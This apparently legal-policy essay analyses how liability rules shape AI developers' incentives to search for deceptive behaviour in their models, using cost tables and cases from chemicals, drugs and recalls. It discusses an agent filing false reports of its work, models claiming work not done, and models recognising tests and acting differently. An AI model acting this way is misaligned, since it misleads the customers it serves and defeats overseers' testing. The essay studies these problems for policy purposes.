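If the law treats the developer as knowing what the search would have shown, and courts always get this right, not searching costs the developer $12 million, so it will search. But if customers can prove what the search would have shown only a quarter of the time, not searching costs $3 million and the search no longer pays. The developer breaks even when customers can prove it about 42% of the time.

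*When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (Dana, 2010) cites the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld, who thinks manufacturers escape liability for many risks they could have discovered because it is so hard to prove what reasonable testing would have revealed.

As long as the bookkeeping agent's logs survive, it is easy to prove that a search would have exposed the deception, because an expert can run the comparison and count the mismatches. Constructive knowledge should therefore make that developer look. But it gives developers the least reason to look for the deception that is hardest to detect. Suppose a model gives subtly false advice that contradicts no record. If one customer in five notices and a quarter of those can prove that a search would have exposed it, the developer expects to pay only $600,000 for not searching.

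This model leaves out three reasons to search: a developer's reputation, its employees' wish to know whether their product works, and its promises to large customers. It also leaves out the cost of delaying a release, which could easily exceed $2 million for companies racing each other.

### Finding out too late

A developer has less reason to search once customers are losing money. Suppose it considers the same search after release, when half of the $40 million in harm has happened. If it finds the fault, it pays $10 million for the fix, and its findings allow past victims to prove $20 million in claims. The average cost of searching rises to $11 million. The developer then does better by not looking, unless courts would get the answer right at least 92% of the time.

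Dana gives a more extreme example, in which a company sells a cosmetic containing nanoparticles. A test after release would cost almost nothing and would almost certainly reveal the harm. The company would then withdraw the product and owe $3 million to people who had already used it. If it doesn't test, its liability could reach $400 million, but there is only a 0.7% chance that anyone else will connect the injuries to the product. Its expected liability is then $2.8 million, so not testing saves it $200,000 on average.

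Recalls can create the same incentive. Ben-Shahar argues in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (2005) that heavier liability can lead to fewer and later recalls, because a recall prevents future injuries but can prompt lawsuits over past ones. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year of the recall, Bayer faced close to 15,000 suits.

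### What happened in other industries

The Baycol figures show that a recall can be very expensive, but they don't show that Bayer delayed one to avoid the expense. Some of the new plaintiffs presumably had good claims and learned of them from the recall.

The evidence from chemicals has a similar limit. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. We would expect this if liability discouraged testing, but testing also costs money, and customers rarely pay more for a chemical because somebody has studied it. Wagner blamed markets and weak regulation as well as the courts.

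Juries sometimes punish companies for not studying the risks of their products. Wagner describes a Texas trial over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its maker, Merrell, had not studied whether it caused birth defects until after it went on sale. The jury awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, although the evidence that the drug caused birth defects was weak. Jurors later said they had spent more time on the company's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. In lawsuits over breast implants, which manufacturers had also tested too little, two-thirds of the verdicts for patients included punitive damages.

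But the Texas Supreme Court threw out the Bendectin award in 1997 because no reliable evidence showed that the drug had caused the injury. In 2013 American regulators approved a drug with the same ingredients. Merrell may well have been careless, but better research would probably not have shown that Bendectin caused birth defects. If a jury treats poor testing as proof of what good testing would have found, it can deem a company to have known something that wasn't true.

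AI developers have not stopped looking for deception altogether. OpenAI has published how often GPT-5.4 claims to have done work it has not done, even though a customer's lawyer could use those figures against the company. Rane's claim that the makers of the main proprietary models publish no tests of how their models could go wrong is therefore out of date.

Testing can also help a developer in court. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died, alleges in a suit that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of a model into one week. Ramakrishnan quotes the company's answer, which relies on "thorough testing" before release and on its published results.

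### Making it costlier not to look

The table below shows how several remedies would change the developer's average costs, in millions of dollars. The figures are based on a 25% chance that customers can prove what a search would have shown, except where a remedy changes that chance.

| Remedy | No search | Search before release | Search after half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 11 |
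| Double damages for failing to investigate | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Presumption against a developer that did not search, with customers winning 75% of the time | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| No liability for harm before the search | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Customers may not use the findings as evidence | 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Mandatory testing, with a certain fine of $10 million | 13 | 5 | 11 |

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that injures someone and has not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. Legislatures could impose similar damages on a developer that has not hired credible independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, the company's officers and directors could be personally liable.

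In the table, doubling the damages is enough to make a search before release worthwhile. But a developer pays extra damages only if a customer wins. If customers notice and prove just 5% of cases, the damages would have to be more than eight times the harm to make the search worthwhile, which could bankrupt the developer before it paid in full. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes like these can fully counteract the incentive to look away.

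Extra damages can also encourage superficial testing. Suppose the developer runs a test that costs $100,000 and has a 1% chance of finding the fault. If the test counts as an investigation, the developer avoids double damages and expects to pay about $3.1 million in total. That is less than the $5 million cost of a proper search, and customers are hardly safer. To prevent this, a court would have to judge how good the search was, which brings back the problem of proof.

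Wagner proposed a rebuttable presumption. If a manufacturer had not done a minimum amount of testing, a victim would only have to show that she had been exposed to the product and had a serious illness that it might have caused. The court would then presume that the product caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. The equivalent for AI would be to presume that a search would have found the fault, but only if the developer had skipped a basic test.

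Wagner doubted that judges alone could decide what the basic test should be, and wanted a national checklist. As a temporary minimum, she proposed a single laboratory test on *Salmonella* bacteria. More than 80% of the chemicals that tested positive caused cancer in rodents, but the test missed perhaps half of the chemicals that did. Wagner accepted this crude test because it was cheap and because a clear requirement would prevent long disputes about how much testing was enough.

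A fixed checklist is riskier for AI than for chemicals, because a model can recognize a test and behave differently. Wagner would also have given manufacturers five to ten years to comply, which is far too long for models that developers replace within months. A checklist for AI could instead describe the task and let the details change. For example, it could call for comparing an agent's reports with the records of its work, using a fresh sample of real tasks.

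Courts can also shift the burden of proof without a checklist. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Wagner discusses, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool with no lifeguard, although an inspector had warned the hotel three times. Nobody saw how they died. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a Missouri appeals court excused gaps in the evidence presented by a chemical plant's neighbors because the company had failed to record what it released.

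The same reasoning applies to a developer that chose not to keep the two yes-or-no facts that would have revealed its agent's false reports. If the missing records make the question impossible to answer, shifting the burden would raise the cost of not searching to nearly the full $12 million. But the developer might also have to pay for deception that no search could have found, which would give it a reason to run nearly useless searches as legal protection. Courts should therefore shift the burden only when the developer skipped a search that reasonable care required or failed to keep records it should have kept.

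### Making it cheaper to look

Wagner also proposed rewarding manufacturers with immunity from suit if they completed a full set of state-of-the-art tests, published the results and found little risk. The immunity would hold even if the product later turned out to be harmful. Rane would likewise consider safe harbors (protection from liability) for developers that share information about dangerous behavior, but only in extraordinary or low-risk cases.

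Immunity is worth most under strict liability, where even a developer that searched properly might have to pay a great deal for faults nobody could have found. Negligence law already gives that developer a defense against such claims, so immunity mainly gives it more certainty.

Immunity could protect developers that run weak tests. If the token test above were enough for immunity, the developer would pay about $200,000 on average and customers would bear $11.6 million in losses. To keep companies from biasing or falsifying their research, Wagner suggested detailed testing protocols and stronger criminal penalties for scientific misconduct. For AI, immunity should at least end when the developer substantially changes the model or when a much better test becomes available.

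Dana would offer liability relief to nanotechnology companies that volunteer to test their products, accept government oversight, give the public access to the key results and carry insurance to compensate injured people. The companies would remain liable for failing to act on dangers they actually knew about.

Relief can also encourage a company to search too late. In the table, if relief frees the developer from paying for past harm, searching after half the harm has occurred costs it the same $5 million as searching before release, but customers have by then lost $6 million on average. Dana would therefore offer relief only to companies that test both before and after release, although he concedes that the extra cost would lead some not to test at all.

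Relief also does little to motivate a developer that expects not to be caught. Even with complete relief for past harm, searching costs $5 million and not searching costs $3 million. The law would have to combine relief with a penalty for not looking. Adding double damages for failing to investigate would make searching less expensive than not searching at either time.

A narrower option is a law that protects the findings of a search. American evidence rules already prevent a victim from using a company's later repairs to prove negligence, but courts often admit the internal investigation that led to the repairs. In the table, protecting the findings lowers the cost of a late search from $11 million to $6.5 million, because customers can again prove only a quarter of their past losses.

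Experience in aviation gives some support for protecting people who report problems. American pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will usually not fine them or suspend their licenses for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. Pilots have filed more than a million reports. But the protection covers only the regulator's penalties, not lawsuits by injured passengers.

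The objection to protecting findings from lawsuits is that it takes evidence away from the people who need it most. A customer who lost $5,000 to a false report should not have a weaker case because the developer investigated. A better rule would let her use the findings to get compensation, but bar her from using them to seek punitive damages if the developer disclosed them promptly and fixed the fault.

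None of these rules protects the employees who look for deception. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

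The public record does not settle which account is right. If the company's account is right, it enforced a confidentiality rule that any developer might need. But researchers who believe the other account may become less willing to write down suspicions or share them with outsiders, and the company would then learn less about its own models.

### Requiring the search

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they investigate properly. Enforcing this requirement doesn't depend on a customer discovering the deception or proving what a search would have shown. If the law required the search in the example and a developer that skipped it was certain to be fined $10 million, the cost of not searching would rise from $3 million to $13 million. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for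 a first violation would raise it only to $4 million, still less than the $5 million cost of the search.

A required search also gives the developer a stronger reason to fix the fault. Once independent testers report the fault, the developer has actual knowledge of it, and releasing the agent unfixed would expose the developer to the full $40 million and probably to punitive damages. Paying $10 million for the fix is then much cheaper.

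Mandatory testing can also fail. Wagner cites a finding that the Environmental Protection Agency had required tests for only 4% of new chemicals through 1983. Dana doubts that regulators can keep testing rules up to date in a fast-moving industry, and points out that even a mandatory system needs companies to cooperate. If a regulator required 3,000 tests of every bookkeeping agent, the developer in the example would still pass with a fault that affects 200 customers a month.

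Independent testers reduce this problem if they can choose their own tests and follow up on odd results. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI already have some of that freedom, but only because the companies agreed to it. A developer that fears what the assessors might find can decline to renew the agreement. If the law guaranteed their access, the developer could no longer stay ignorant by sending them away.
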